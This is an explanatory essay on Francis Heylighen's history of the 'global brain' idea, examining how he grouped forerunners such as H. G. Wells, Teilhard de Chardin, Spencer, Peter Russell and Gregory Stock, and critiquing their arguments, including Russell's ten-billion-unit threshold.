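# The intellectual precursors of the Global Brain, as reviewed by Francis Heylighen

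## What is the global brain, and how did Heylighen sort its ancestors?

The global brain is the network formed by the world's people and the computers, knowledge stores and communication links that connect them, regarded as one thinking system. On this view, the network makes decisions, solves problems, learns new connections and discovers new ideas, roughly as a brain does with its neurons, and nobody is in charge of it. Versions of the idea appeared well before the Internet, under names such as the World Brain and the noosphere.

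Francis Heylighen's *Conceptions of a Global Brain* (2011) is a short history of these versions. Heylighen works in cybernetics, the study of communication, control and levels of organisation in complex systems, and he ends the history with his own theory. He calls the global brain a metaphor for an "emerging, collectively intelligent network" and adds, "No individual, organization or machine is in control of this system". Its intelligence is spread over all its human and mechanical parts and emerges from their interactions.

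That condition excludes a supercomputer that ran the world, or a world government with an excellent database. It also fits some of the ancestors badly. The novelist H. G. Wells wanted a permanent institution with a large staff, and Heylighen praises the Web as more open and democratic than the centralised systems people had imagined earlier. So a writer can count as an ancestor in Heylighen's history without having imagined a global brain in his sense.

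The definition is about ten years older than the 2011 text. It appears almost word for word in *From Intelligent Networks to the Global Brain* (2001), the announcement of a workshop that Heylighen chaired in Brussels in July 2001. The organisers still hoped to agree on a definition there, and they set four requirements for papers. The system under discussion had to consist of interacting human and technological components. It had to show mind-like abilities, such as problem-solving or learning. Those abilities had to emerge from many components rather than sit in one or a few. And the implications had to be at least potentially global. A very large encyclopedia that only stores what people put in fails the second requirement. Heylighen similarly judges that Wikipedia approaches a "world memory" but remains far from an active, autonomous global brain.

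Since 2011, the definition has shifted a little, from the network to the intelligence it produces. *The Global Brain as a model of the future information society* (Heylighen and Lenartowicz, 2017) defines the global brain as the distributed intelligence that emerges from people and machines as they interact over the Internet. Heylighen sorted the ancestors under the earlier definition.

### Heylighen and the Principia Cybernetica Project

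Heylighen is a professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, where he studies how complex and intelligent organisation arises. For many years he was also an editor of the Principia Cybernetica Project, an attempt to build a philosophy of evolution and cybernetics as a linked text with many authors.

In *History of the Principia Cybernetica Project*, on the Principia Cybernetica Web, the founders describe how the project began. The plan came from Valentin Turchin, a physicist and computer scientist who had to leave the Soviet Union for the United States in 1977 because of his political activity. Turchin had built a philosophy around the "metasystem transition", his term for the evolution of a new level of control over previously separate systems. He wanted to develop this philosophy into an integrated system with several contributors. In 1987 he came into contact with Cliff Joslyn, a systems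 theorist and software engineer, who suggested building it as a hypertext network of concepts that the contributors would maintain by email. They founded the project and wrote a "Cybernetic Manifesto", and in the autumn of 1989 Joslyn began posting their documents to a mailing list for cyberneticists.

Heylighen was one of those who answered. He sent detailed comments on the philosophy, the hypertext form and the link between the two, and joined as third editor in spring 1990. The project opened Belgium's first Web server in July 1993. On his biographical page, *Francis Heylighen*, he describes the project as "essentially dormant" since Turchin's death.

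Heylighen's involvement in this history matters when reading his account of it. He and Turchin worked on evolutionary cybernetics, the theory he recommends at the end, and three of the authors he reviews (Peter Russell, Joël de Rosnay and Gregory Stock) belonged to a discussion group he had co-founded.

### From draft to anthology

The text was slow to reach print. In 2001 the workshop's organisers planned to publish a selection of papers in the journal *Foundations of Science*. An undated draft of Heylighen's *Conceptions of a Global Brain* bears the name of a different journal, *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, and is labelled as part of a special issue that grew out of the workshop. Its newest references date from 2002, so he probably wrote it within a year or two of the meeting. His own list, *Scientific Publications Francis Heylighen*, has the paper under 2005 as "in press"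 at that journal, and still did after he had begun adding papers from 2011.

In 2011 the history appeared as a chapter in the volume *Evolution: Cosmic, Biological, and Social*. The mention of a special issue had gone; Heylighen now wrote that the 2001 workshop had partly inspired the paper. (The journal did run a special issue on the global brain in 2017, with Heylighen and Marta Lenartowicz as editors.)

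A third version is dated 2012 and names an anthology, *From Big Bang to Global Civilization*, from the University of California Press. That anthology seems to have changed its title and publisher before it appeared. *From Big Bang to Galactic Civilizations* (Rodrigue, Grinin and Korotayev, 2015), the first of three volumes, does not include Heylighen's chapter. *From Big Bang to Galactic Civilization* (Rodrigue, Grinin and Korotaev, 2017), published by Primus Books, completed the set. The 2012 text is nearly the same as the 2011 one, apart from light editing that removed some caution but added no new argument. In 2011 Heylighen "will try to classify" the contributions and sketches an approach that "attempts to integrate" them. In the 2012 version of *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, he simply classifies them, and the approach "integrates" them.

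The changes between the draft and the 2011 chapter are more substantial, and most of them concern the Web. The draft presents the next stage of the Web as the "semantic web", a plan by the Web's inventor, Tim Berners-Lee, and others to label online information with agreed categories so that programs could interpret it. Hopes for it were high in Heylighen's circle at the time. In the 2003 paper *Time-scales, Meaning, and Availability of Information in a Global Brain*, Gershenson, Mayer-Kress and colleagues compared the Internet to an infant brain that cannot yet tell useful information from noise, and looked to the semantic web to supply the missing meaning. By 2011 Heylighen had doubts. He gives examples of questions such a web should be able to answer, such as which birds cannot fly and when Richard Nixon married, but reports that the plan had proved much harder than its designers foresaw.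 The world does not divide neatly into strict categories that all users accept and that a program without human experience can understand.

The later version replaces the semantic web with Wikipedia, which the draft did not mention, as the success story. Heylighen notes that by 2010 the English Wikipedia held over three million articles, with smaller versions in more than 200 other languages. To explain its growth, he adds the concept of "stigmergy", in which people coordinate through the traces their work leaves in a shared medium. Someone writes half an article, a second person sees the gap and fills it, and a third corrects the second, without anyone assigning the tasks. As work accumulates in the medium, there is more to prompt further contributions. The draft had relied on algorithms of Heylighen's own design to show how the Web might become intelligent, but he could now also cite a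 system that millions of people had already built. He also added two passages on how groups restrain free riders, who benefit from cooperation without contributing.

Through all of this the three families and their members stayed as they were.

### The three families

Heylighen sorts the authors by their "guiding metaphor or source of inspiration", and he gives the resulting groups the names organicism, encyclopedism and emergentism.

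Organicism treats society, or the whole planet, as a living system. Factories digest raw materials, roads and railways carry the products like arteries, and every institution helps keep the body alive. Heylighen traces the comparison back to Aristotle and gives most space to the Victorian philosopher and sociologist Herbert Spencer, who held that a society, like an animal, grows more complex as it grows larger and its parts become more dependent on one another. But Spencer rejected the likeness to a brain, on which the idea of the global brain depends. He argued that consciousness in a higher animal sits in one small part of the body, whereas in a society it is spread through all the members. Heylighen attributes this view to Spencer having no concept of a global information network. He also records a political objection, that people have often compared society to a body to defend the existing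 order. His example is the Roman consul Menenius Agrippa, who calmed the rebellious plebeians by telling them that if the hands rise against the other organs, the whole body dies.

Encyclopedism covers projects to build a universal store or network of knowledge. It became prominent in the eighteenth century with the French *Encyclopedia* of Diderot and d'Alembert. By the end of the nineteenth century, there was too much knowledge for any single publication, and the Belgian Paul Otlet began organising it as a system of linked documents. In 1935 he imagined that anyone could sit in an armchair and read a chosen passage from a distance on an individual screen. The family also includes the later inventors of hypertext, followed by the Web and Wikipedia.

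Emergentists see the global brain as a higher level of consciousness that will arise from humanity as people become more closely connected. Heylighen compares this expectation to older religious ideas of the self merging into something larger, such as Buddhist nirvana.

Strictly speaking, only organicism rests on a metaphor, because it describes society by comparing it to something else. Encyclopedists propose to build an institution or a machine, which may or may not work, and emergentists make a forecast. Evidence bears on the three in different ways, so Heylighen criticises them for different things. He says organicists ignore conflict and so tend to favour the status quo, encyclopedists trust too much in rational planning, and emergentists indulge in wishful thinking. Between his draft and the 2011 version, he softened his criticism of the encyclopedists, from "ignoring" the potential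 for conflict to only tending to ignore it. He also made his description of the emergentists harsher by changing their expectation that a global brain would emerge to an expectation that it would "miraculously emerge".

The grouping seems to have been new with the draft. Heylighen's reading list for the project, Principia Cybernetica Web's *References on the Global Brain / Superorganism*, already included all five authors examined in the following sections, but it listed them by date of first publication and did not group them into families. In April 2003 the list had no entry for Otlet or the pioneers of hypertext, so Wells was nearly the only forerunner on the knowledge side. The workshop announcement had traced the idea only to the vision of society as an organism, and had named both Spencer and the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin as sources. In the history, Heylighen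 put Teilhard and Spencer in different families and gave the encyclopedists a long lineage of their own.

### Where the five authors fall

The table gives the books that Heylighen cites for each author, with the dates of the editions he used.

| Author | Book | Heading in the 2011 text |
|---|---|---|
| H. G. Wells | *World Brain* (1938) | Encyclopedism |
| Pierre Teilhard de Chardin | *Le Phénomène Humain* (1955) | Emergentism |
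| Joël de Rosnay | *The Macroscope* (1979) | Organicism |
| Joël de Rosnay | *The Symbiotic Man* (2000) | Evolutionary cybernetics |
| Peter Russell | *The Awakening Earth* (1982) | Emergentism |
| Gregory Stock | *Metaman* (1993) | Organicism |

De Rosnay, a French systems theorist, appears twice in Heylighen's review. Heylighen describes his "macroscope" under organicism, as a way of studying large wholes much as one uses a microscope to study small parts. He discusses de Rosnay's cybiont, a planetary organism made of people, machines and networks, in the closing section. Heylighen gives very little space to *The Symbiotic Man*, the source for the cybiont. He cites it in the closing section and once earlier, with only a "cf." beside the hope that humanity might turn from the Earth's parasite into its partner. The phrase "symbiotic man" occurs only in his list of references.

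Russell could also fit under two headings. He made the organicist argument that global society resembles an organism, using a theory of living systems, and then discussed the development of its mind. Heylighen classified him by the second theme.

Besides these five, Heylighen covers Comte, Durkheim, the systems theorist James Grier Miller, James Lovelock with his Gaia hypothesis, Edgar Allan Poe, the United Nations official Robert Muller, the Chevalier de Ramsay, and the hypertext pioneers Vannevar Bush, Douglas Engelbart and Theodore Nelson. He also covers the theologian Max Wildiers, the futurist Jerome Glenn, the complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress, and the evolutionary thinkers Donald Campbell, John Stewart and Robert Wright. He discusses some of them in a line and others at length.

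Heylighen promises an "approximately historical order", but he keeps to it only within each family, so the reader goes from Stock in 1993 back to the Chevalier de Ramsay, who around 1737 described a universal dictionary as an aim of freemasonry. Authors in the same family had not necessarily read one another. Heylighen states that people proposed the global brain "independently under many different names and guises". Where he does see an influence, he usually mentions it. For example, he says that Russell offered a simpler and more modern version of Teilhard's philosophy, and that Turchin chose the title of his main book, *The Phenomenon of Science*, as a tribute to Teilhard's *The Phenomenon of Man*. He writes only that Otlet and Wells had their ideas at about the same time, and that de Rosnay independently reached a conception similar to Turchin's. He offers no letters, citations or reading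 histories to support the general claim of independence, so where he names no influence, a similarity between two authors is weak evidence that either influenced the other.

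## What did Wells and Teilhard each want to unify?

Heylighen put Wells among the encyclopedists and Teilhard among the emergentists, although both expected humanity to acquire something like a common mind. Wells wanted to unify knowledge so that people everywhere would reason from the same facts, while Teilhard expected their minds to unite.

### Wells's World Brain

*World Brain* (Wells, 1938) collects the lectures and essays in which Wells had developed his plan over the previous two years. He complained that people already had much of the knowledge they needed to run the world's affairs but had never put it together. His main example was the 1919 peace conference at Versailles. He thought everything needed for a stable settlement possibly existed "in bits and fragments", but the delegates used very little of it. He credited the economist John Maynard Keynes with showing that they did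 not even know what there was to know. His other example was Franklin Roosevelt, who asked America's experts for help when he became president. They had nothing thought-out to offer, so he went from one adviser to another and experimented, and the experts later wrote sharp criticisms of his mistakes.

Wells wanted somebody to assemble the knowledge scattered among scientists, but he disagreed with some of his scientific friends, who concluded that experts should govern. He told the Royal Institution in London in November 1936 that "science and not men of science" should rule. He asked his audience to compare twelve scientists with twelve clerks off the morning train. Each scientist knows something the others do not, like a piece of a jigsaw puzzle, whereas the clerks all know much the same things. But in a burning hotel, the clerks would probably do just as well as the scientists.

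A new institution would do the assembling. Wells called it the World Encyclopaedia or the World Brain, and he had a fairly definite idea of how to start it:

1. A society of promoters would campaign for the encyclopaedia and get as many people as possible to ask for one.
2. Authorities in each field would list the books, articles and statements that best set out its findings. Wells guessed that this "key bibliography" would run to ten or twenty thousand items, and admitted that he didn't really know.
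3. A general editorial board and departmental boards would take over as permanent bodies, with premises and a literary staff.
4. The editors would build the text mainly from extracts and quotations, with the approval of leading authorities. If someone had already stated a thing clearly, Wells saw no point in asking "some inferior hand" to restate it.
5. The main text would be in a single language, preferably English, and translators would work from that.

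By 1937 Wells was imagining twenty to forty volumes in libraries, schools, newspaper offices and ministries, with editors replacing each volume as it went out of date. The institution would be centred on its files and conference rooms, and would correspond constantly with every university and research institute. Specialists could criticise how their own subjects were treated and propose changes. Wells expected the institution to pay for itself, because it would control so many of the best sources that it would be "in effect a world monopoly".

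Wells had also become interested in microfilm. The British Museum library was filming the 4,000 books it held from before 1550, and he foresaw that a student anywhere in the world could use a projector at home to examine an exact copy of any document. Complete copies kept in Peru, China, Iceland and Central Africa would also protect the collection from war. The organisation could now take "the form of a network", centralised "mentally but perhaps not physically".

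That is still some way from a global brain in Heylighen's sense, which nobody controls. *Organism and Superorganism*, Wraith's study of Wells's interest in insect colonies, finds that during the First World War Wells wanted humanity to cohere into a single organism but could never quite conceive of a purely distributed intelligence. He thought unification needed a guiding centre. Microfilm did not change this much, because the same editors would decide what went into the files even if the files were in forty countries.

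Paul Otlet wanted to record more than Wells did and was less concerned with editing the record. In the 1935 passage about the reader in an armchair, which Heylighen translates, Otlet also imagined machinery that would register everything in the universe, and everything people produced, as it came into being, creating the world's "true duplicate". Wells thought that people already had more unsorted knowledge than they could use, so he wanted someone to digest it for them. Heylighen judges that neither man had a clear idea of the technology his plan would need.

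### How much control did Wells want?

Heylighen gives Wells a long quotation, taken from a magazine essay of 1937, and the cuts in it matter. It calls the encyclopaedia "a way to world peace", and after an ellipsis it ends with "dissolving human conflict into unity". In the missing words Wells names what would do the dissolving, a "common ideology" drawn from the encyclopaedia, and calls it only a possible means. Heylighen also leaves out the most alarming sentence of the 1936 lecture, where Wells compares the growing organisation to a network of nerves and calls it "a system of mental control about the globe". (The same sentence promises "directing without tyranny".)

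The information scientist W. Boyd Rayward (1999), in *H.G. Wells's Idea of a World Brain*, argues that "notions of social repression and control" are part of the thinking behind Wells's plan, and he extends this criticism to later theories of the global brain. Heylighen cites the article when he calls the Web more democratic than earlier centralised schemes, but he does not mention the criticism. Shadurski (2020), in *The Singularity and H. G. Wells's Conception of the World Brain*, writes that Rayward expected "doctrinal conformity", with dissent and diversity suffering most.

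Wells did not want a dictatorship. He saw "hardly a pin to choose" between dictators of the Left and of the Right, and thought a world run by professors might be as bad as one run by theologians. In America in 1937 he warned against "an improvised knowledge dictatorship" and said he wanted nothing that would override the independence of universities or individual scholars. He added that an encyclopaedia for all mankind could not include a narrow dogma without also including criticism of it.

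Wells told people who feared that everyone would end up thinking alike that life is no richer when every clock in a town keeps its own time and sailors have no charts. This is a good reply for clocks and charts, because nobody loses any freedom by agreeing on the depth of a harbour. But Wells also wanted the encyclopaedia to supply a common purpose, and two people who agree on all the facts about a war can still want different sides to win. He tended to play this down. He thought that human brains were "very much of a pattern" and that much apparent disagreement came from terminology, upbringing or vanity. He expected the encyclopaedia to "compel men to come to terms with one another".

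Rayward's charge is hard to dismiss, even though Wells had good intentions. In the preface, Wells speaks of a "ruling World Brain". Schools everywhere would use its text as their standard source, and specialists would keep a "watching brief to prevent the corruption of the popular mind". He gave those specialists a way to object, but described no way for ordinary readers to do so, or for anyone to remove a bad editor. He also considered it an advantage that the project need not "win majorities before it gets going".

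Some of the case against Wells depends on his earlier books, though. In *A Modern Utopia* (1905) he had placed nearly all responsible government in the hands of the "samurai", a voluntary order open to any intelligent adult over twenty-five who could pass a test. Shadurski defends the World Brain as a way past barriers of race, gender and class, and describes it as administered by technocrats of this kind. Wells may have changed his mind, since he does not mention the samurai in either of his main lectures on the encyclopaedia and dismisses "dreams of an authoritative élite" in the 1936 lecture.

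In the 2026 essay *H. G. Wells's World Brain and the Plight of the Invisible Worker*, the writer Alex Wright compares the samurai to the skilled and influential people now building AI. Wright doubts that a single interpretation of reality can ever be neutral, and warns of "intellectual totalitarianism". He also criticizes Wells for not asking how the workers behind the World Brain would earn a living or what power they would have, and sees the same neglect of the people who label data and rate answers for AI companies.

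The complaint about labour is only partly fair to Wells. He expected thousands of people to do this work for every one who did it in 1937, and thought the editors would be "very important and distinguished men". His novel *The Shape of Things to Come*, in a passage Shadurski quotes, gives the knowledge system seventeen million active workers. Wells was open about the need for these workers, though he neglected their wages. Wright is more persuasive about the present, when an AI system can give an answer that looks like a consensus while its users cannot see whose work went into it. Wells at least promised his readers complete references to the original sources.

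Heylighen's own objection to encyclopedism concerns planning more than control. He argues that the world's knowledge is complex, dependent on context and always changing, which makes it intrinsically difficult to unify from a centre, and that the encyclopedists relied too much on rational organisation. Wells had anticipated some of this. He wanted continual revision, expected publishers and propagandists to try to capture the project, and by 1937 was warning against fixing its constitution too early, since a living institution "should grow rather than be made". His only answer to the difficulty of unifying knowledge was his belief that people agree more than they seem to.

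Wikipedia's history mostly supports Heylighen over Wells. Wikipedia outgrew every earlier encyclopedia without boards of authorities to approve its extracts, and it has separate versions in hundreds of languages, whereas Wells wanted one master text. It also hasn't brought world peace, although Wells could fairly reply that he had asked for a common education, not just a free reference work.

### Teilhard's noosphere

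Teilhard de Chardin proposed no institution. The clearest short statement of his view is his January 1947 journal article, *The Formation of the Noosphere*. He had written his main book between 1938 and 1940, according to the University of Hamburg, but it came out only in 1955, after his death, because the Vatican had suppressed his work.

Teilhard started from what Heylighen calls the law of complexity-consciousness. As matter becomes organised into larger systems, with more parts and more connections between them, it also becomes more conscious. Teilhard held that complexity and consciousness rise together "like related quantities", from the simplest matter up. The human brain, with its billions of connected cells, is the highest point so far, and the next step would have to be a system of connected brains. In a Slovak article on the concept, Jasečková and Konvit give his full sequence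 as elementary particle, molecule, cell, organism, social group, planetary consciousness and finally the Omega Point.

The article explains why the brains should connect. Until humans appeared, evolution spread out like a fan, with each group of species dividing and moving away from the others. Human branches began to draw together because humans acquired reflection, the ability to know that they know, which let them plan, communicate and learn from one another. Humans also live on a sphere, so as their numbers grow they cannot get away from each other and are pressed into ever closer contact. The result is the noosphere, a layer of thought around the Earth, above the layer of living matter.

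Teilhard describes this layer as having real organs. He argues that schools, libraries, laws and traditions form the first of these, since they now serve as humanity's system of heredity and store more than any set of chromosomes could. He is replying to the biologist Jean Rostand. A newborn child is as helpless today as it was a hundred thousand years ago, and Rostand had taken this to mean that human progress remains superficial because it has not reached the chromosomes.

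Teilhard regards machines as another organ of the noosphere. Other animals turn their limbs into tools, such as pincers or hooves, and cannot turn them back. Humans make tools outside the body, where everyone can share them and each invention builds on the rest, until all the machines on Earth tend towards "a single, vast, organized mechanism". Machines also help build the noosphere's brain. Radio and television already join people in a sort of common consciousness, and the new electronic computers speed up thought itself. The University of Hamburg notes that Teilhard's supporters believe he predicted the Internet. He foresaw a worldwide network of communication and thought, but in the 1947 article he values computers for their speed in research and does not describe them exchanging messages.

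Teilhard, who called the Noosphere "a stupendous thinking machine", was cheerful even about mass unemployment. Machines were putting tens of millions out of work, and economists wanted to find them new jobs in industry. He called this aim "a biological absurdity", because life had always advanced by making some functions automatic and freeing energy for higher ones. He saw the unemployed as free to think, and expected research to absorb them.

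Teilhard concedes that every member of the noosphere thinks, unlike the cells of a brain, and that no centre of superhuman consciousness has yet appeared on Earth. For the present, he claims that people thinking together reach ideas, such as the atom or evolution, that none of them could have reached alone.

Teilhard drops this caution when he turns to the future. He predicts that the two great power blocs will merge, that sympathy and perhaps telepathy will spread through humanity, and that thought will gather around a single focus. Beyond that he places an "ultra-center", outside time and space, which preserves everything irreplaceable in the world. This is the Omega Point, and here, he says, "we come to the problem of God". He argues that people can't go on working if they know that everything will end in nothing, so something must survive. His whole case for the Omega Point depends on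 this step, but a need for permanence is no evidence that anything is permanent.

Teilhard also answered the objection that such unity would crush the individual. He argued that people in a good team, or two people in love, become more themselves by uniting, and that only mechanical forms of association turn them into gear-wheels. Wells had answered a similar fear by pointing to clocks and timetables. Teilhard's answer is warmer, but it assumes that what is true of two lovers is also true of the whole species.

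### Who coined the word "noosphere"?

Heylighen's history never mentions the Russian geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky, but the reading list he compiled for Principia Cybernetica Web states that Teilhard "popularized Vernadsky's term". Teilhard, however, wrote in 1947 that he had named the noosphere himself.

The reading list is almost certainly wrong about the origin of the term "noosphere". Vernadsky wrote that he had met the concept in lectures that the French philosopher and mathematician Édouard Le Roy gave in Paris in 1927. Jasečková and Konvit also trace the term to Le Roy in that year, as does Bychkov (2021) in *The transition of the biosphere into the noösphere*, adding that Vernadsky's lectures at the Sorbonne had influenced Le Roy. Le Roy stressed that he had worked on the idea with Teilhard, and some accounts find the word in Teilhard's writings as early as 1922. The Environment &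 Society Portal describes an exchange among all three men in Paris between 1922 and 1925. Most likely, Teilhard coined the word, Le Roy made it public and Vernadsky adopted it.

Vernadsky still deserves a place in the history because he meant something different by "noosphere". His noosphere is a new state of the biosphere, which humanity brings about by acting as a geological force, and it has no Omega Point. Vidal (2021) concludes in *Teilhard's Formation of the Noosphere* that one can accept a noosphere without accepting Teilhard's synthesis of science and religion.

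### Medawar's attack and the best defence

The British biologist Peter Medawar reviewed *The Phenomenon of Man* for the journal *Mind* in 1961. He thought most of it was nonsense, and excused Teilhard of dishonesty only because Teilhard had taken great pains to deceive himself first. His serious objection was that Teilhard borrows words such as "energy", "tension" and "force" from physics, uses them as metaphors, and then reasons as if they had kept their scientific meaning.

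In the 1947 article, Teilhard compares the noosphere to a heavenly body that heats as it contracts, and gives it a "psychic temperature". He calls people "human molecules" and suggests that, since mere atoms attract each other so strongly, we can expect a great deal from bonds between people. But the strength of a chemical bond is no evidence about human sympathy. He also writes that complexity and consciousness are "experimentally" inseparable, but describes no experiment and no way to measure consciousness.

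The biologist Julian Huxley, an early defender of Teilhard de Chardin, wrote the introduction to the English edition of *The Phenomenon of Man*. He praised its "threefold synthesis" of matter with mind, past with future, and variety with unity. His praise concerns the book's scope and does not address Medawar's complaint.

Vidal, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, where Heylighen also works, offers a better defence, partly because he concedes so much. He went through the 1947 article line by line and compared it with current science. He abandons Teilhard's belief in orthogenesis, the outdated theory that evolution has a built-in trend towards perfection, and also finds his vitalism a problem. He is wary of calling humanity the "culmination" of the universe, since progress and hierarchy in evolution are hard to define precisely.

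Vidal then looks for alternative mechanisms. Reflection draws people together because they must share a language before they can share thoughts, and this brings some conformity. He interprets the "folding in" of evolution as cultural evolution, in which ideas can spread within a single generation, while genes pass only from one generation to the next. He treats the noosphere as a candidate for a major evolutionary transition, like the one from single cells to many-celled organisms. For the advantage of cohesive groups, which Teilhard mentioned only in a parenthesis, Vidal points to group selection, a theory that biologists mostly dismissed in 1966 and that took long argument to re-establish.

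Researchers can look for evidence about claims like these by comparing how fast a practice and a gene spread, or by checking whether more cohesive groups outlast their rivals. But the mechanisms don't support Teilhard's Omega Point. Selection between groups needs more than one group, so it cannot by itself unite humanity into a single planetary one, and people can use the same media to form new factions as easily as to agree. The noosphere still holds as a description of how people store and share thought.

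### An institution and a process

Wells and Teilhard disagreed most about what would happen if people did nothing. Wells saw "no hope whatever" of more than accidental and passing relief from the world's troubles without a World Encyclopaedia, and he thought humanity might end as the great ape that was "not clever enough". He sometimes sounded more confident, as when he told a congress of documentalists in Paris that the world's mental organisation was about as inevitable as anything in human affairs. But his plan needed money, editors, copyrights and a society to campaign for it, and it could fail if any of these were missing.

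Teilhard de Chardin thought the work was already under way. In 1948, in *The Human Rebound of Evolution and its Consequences*, he repeated that the evolution of life had not stopped but was "now entering a new phase". He asked people to give their leisure to research, but only as a way to join a movement he considered irresistible. This makes his forecast much harder to check than Wells's plan, which raises practical questions such as whether the editors would have agreed with each other and who would have paid them. Teilhard allowed several million years for humanity to complete itself, so a war or a failed international body before then would not count as evidence against his forecast.

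## What did Russell, de Rosnay and Stock add?

Peter Russell, Joël de Rosnay and Gregory Stock all described humanity as a living body, a comparison much older than Wells's encyclopaedia or Teilhard's noosphere. Herbert Spencer developed the comparison in detail in the nineteenth century, but he also argued that such a body could not have a brain.

### Spencer's body without a brain

In *The Principles of Sociology*, Spencer bases his comparison of a society to an animal on the mutual dependence of their parts. If a mammal's lungs stop, its heart soon stops too, and if miners stop work, so do ironworkers. He considers the objection that an animal's cells touch one another while people live apart. Spencer replies that people coordinate through spoken and written language over greater and greater distances, as the parts of an animal do through nerve signals.

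Spencer thought the comparison between a society and an animal broke down over feeling. Most cells in an animal stay in one place for generation after generation, so some can specialise in feeling while others lose it entirely. People move about, and even those who do mechanical work need feeling to do it properly. A society therefore has "no social sensorium", no single place where it feels as a whole. This led Spencer to the political conclusion that a society exists for the benefit of its members, not the other way round.

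The global information network that Heylighen finds missing from Spencer's thinking would not have changed this argument. Spencer already recognized that language carries signals between distant people, and each person on a faster network would still feel separately.

Writers could use the comparison of society to an organism to defend either strong or weak government, depending on the animal they chose. The Spectator reported in March 1875 that the biologist T. H. Huxley called Spencer's views "administrative nihilism". Huxley asked what would happen to an animal if each muscle denied the nervous system's right to interfere with its contractions. The historian James Elwick traces Spencer's more democratic organism to the invertebrates Spencer had learned about in the 1840s and 1850s, whose parts were surprisingly independent and often had simple "brains" of their own.

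A century after Spencer, the systems theorist James Grier Miller made the comparison more systematic. Miller (1978), in *Living Systems*, identified seven levels of living system, from the cell up to the supranational system, and argued that all of them process matter, energy and information through 19 critical subsystems. (Some accounts give twenty, because Jessie Miller added a timer in 1990, as Dean notes in *Living Systems Theory*.)

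### Russell's global brain

Russell, a British physicist interested in Eastern religions, published his book in Britain in 1982 as *The Awakening Earth* and in America in 1983 as *The Global Brain*. Heylighen credits him with coining the expression "global brain", though it may not have been on the first British cover. Heylighen gives *The Global Brain* as the subtitle of the 1982 edition, but the P2P Foundation's *Ten Billion Treshold for Evolutionary Leaps in Cooperation Capacity* lists that edition with the subtitle *Our Next Evolutionary Leap* and has *The Global Brain* only on the 1984 paperback. Russell (2006), in *The Global Brain*, a page on his website, says the book has sold more than 100,000 copies.

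According to PCI's chapter-by-chapter summary, *The Global Brain*, Russell used Miller's 19 subsystems to argue that human society already works much like an organism. (He later counted 18 of them in society, all except reproduction, since humanity has not yet colonised another planet.) He then took up Teilhard's noosphere as the next level of evolution. Teilhard had been willing to wait a very long time for it, but Russell thought people already alive might see it.

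Russell's most developed analogy compares humanity with the brain of an embryo. In *Towards a Global Brain*, a chapter he later revised to include the Web, he describes two phases of growth. Eight weeks after conception, the number of neurons begins to rise by many millions an hour. Five weeks later, this growth slows and the neurons start connecting with one another. By adulthood, many are directly linked to up to a quarter of a million others. He argues that humanity is now passing from the first phase to the second, as population growth slows and telecommunications spread.

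This explains why Russell cared about telephones as well as births, and did not take slower population growth as a sign that development was ending. But natural selection has shaped how an embryo's brain develops by acting on a vast number of earlier brains. There has been only one humanity, with no earlier global brain for selection to act on, so the comparison gives no reason to expect that linking people together will produce thought.

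Russell agreed that connections were not enough. His example was a rumour of a fuel shortage, which sends everybody to fill their tanks even though this makes the shortage worse. He blamed such behaviour on the "skin-encapsulated ego", the habit of seeing oneself as separate from everything outside one's skin. He thought that meditation could loosen this habit, and he did not want coercive laws to control people's behaviour. He also hoped for a critical mass of meditators, citing the Maharishi's claim that an age of enlightenment would dawn if one per cent of humanity practised Transcendental Meditation. He believed that crime already fell in cities where one per cent did.

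This is the weakest part of the book. A driver who meditates still has a reason to fill the tank unless he trusts other drivers to hold back, and Russell suggests little besides more meditation to build that trust. He also predicted that early in the twenty-first century more people would work in a "consciousness industry" than in information, which did not happen.

Reviewers liked the first half of Russell's book better than the second. The PCI summary's writer had admired the book since it came out but thought Russell argued for New Age thinking "rather too earnestly". getAbstract's *The Global Brain Awakens*, a review of the updated edition, calls the comparison between nervous systems and the Web intriguing but complains that the conclusion "collapses into a mire of hokey higher consciousness".

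### Are ten billion units enough?

Russell also had a numerical argument, which made the global brain seem close:

1. A simple living cell contains about 10 billion atoms.
2. The cortex of the human brain, the part responsible for thinking, contains about 10 billion neurons.
3. So about 10 billion units, if they are well enough organised and connected, suffice for a new level of evolution to emerge.
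4. The world's population may level off at about 10 billion, and communications are connecting it.
5. So a new level may emerge soon.

In *The Global Brain as an Emergent Structure from the Worldwide Computing Network* (1995), the complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress and Cathleen Barczys credited this argument to Russell and applied it to the Internet. They counted computers, alongside people, as actively processing information, whereas Russell had treated them as links. In their version, a user at a workstation corresponds to the body of a neuron, the Internet's lines to the fibres that carry the neuron's signals, and a message to a signal crossing a synapse. They noted that the world's population, then 5.7 billion, was "within an order of magnitude" of the threshold.

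Heylighen objected that by 2011 the consensus was that the brain had about 100 billion neurons, not 10 billion, so the world's population would not soon reach a "brain-like" level. The usual figures today come from a 2009 count by Frederico Azevedo, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues, who found about 86 billion neurons in the whole brain and about 16 billion in the cortex. With about 8.3 billion people alive in 2026, the whole brain has roughly ten neurons for every person on Earth, and the cortex has about two.

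Heylighen's objection is weaker than it looks, because the original argument was about the cortex, where the estimate was off by less than a factor of two. The objection is stronger against Russell's revised chapter, where he compares the number of people with the number of nerve cells in the whole brain and calls them "very approximately" equal.

Russell's figure for the cell also leaves out its water, a problem that Mayer-Kress and Barczys mention in a footnote but Heylighen did not notice. The bacterium *E. coli* holds about 40 billion water molecules of three atoms each, which adds 120 billion atoms to the total.

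| Level | What Russell counted | Count | Count with the rest included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple cell | Atoms outside its water | About 10 billion | About 130 billion atoms |
| Brain | Neurons in the cortex | About 10 billion (now 16 billion) | About 86 billion neurons |
| Humanity | People | About 8.3 billion in 2026 | |

Russell gets roughly 10 billion both times because he leaves out the water in the cell and the parts of the brain outside the cortex. Both choices are defensible, since water is not what makes a cell special and the cortex does much of the thinking. But someone who didn't already have 10 billion in mind might have counted differently.

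He also allowed some leeway, thinking the new level might come at 8 billion people or not until 11 billion. Mayer-Kress and Barczys allowed much more. If being within an order of magnitude is close enough, the world's population was already large enough when it reached one billion at the start of the nineteenth century, before the electric telegraph.

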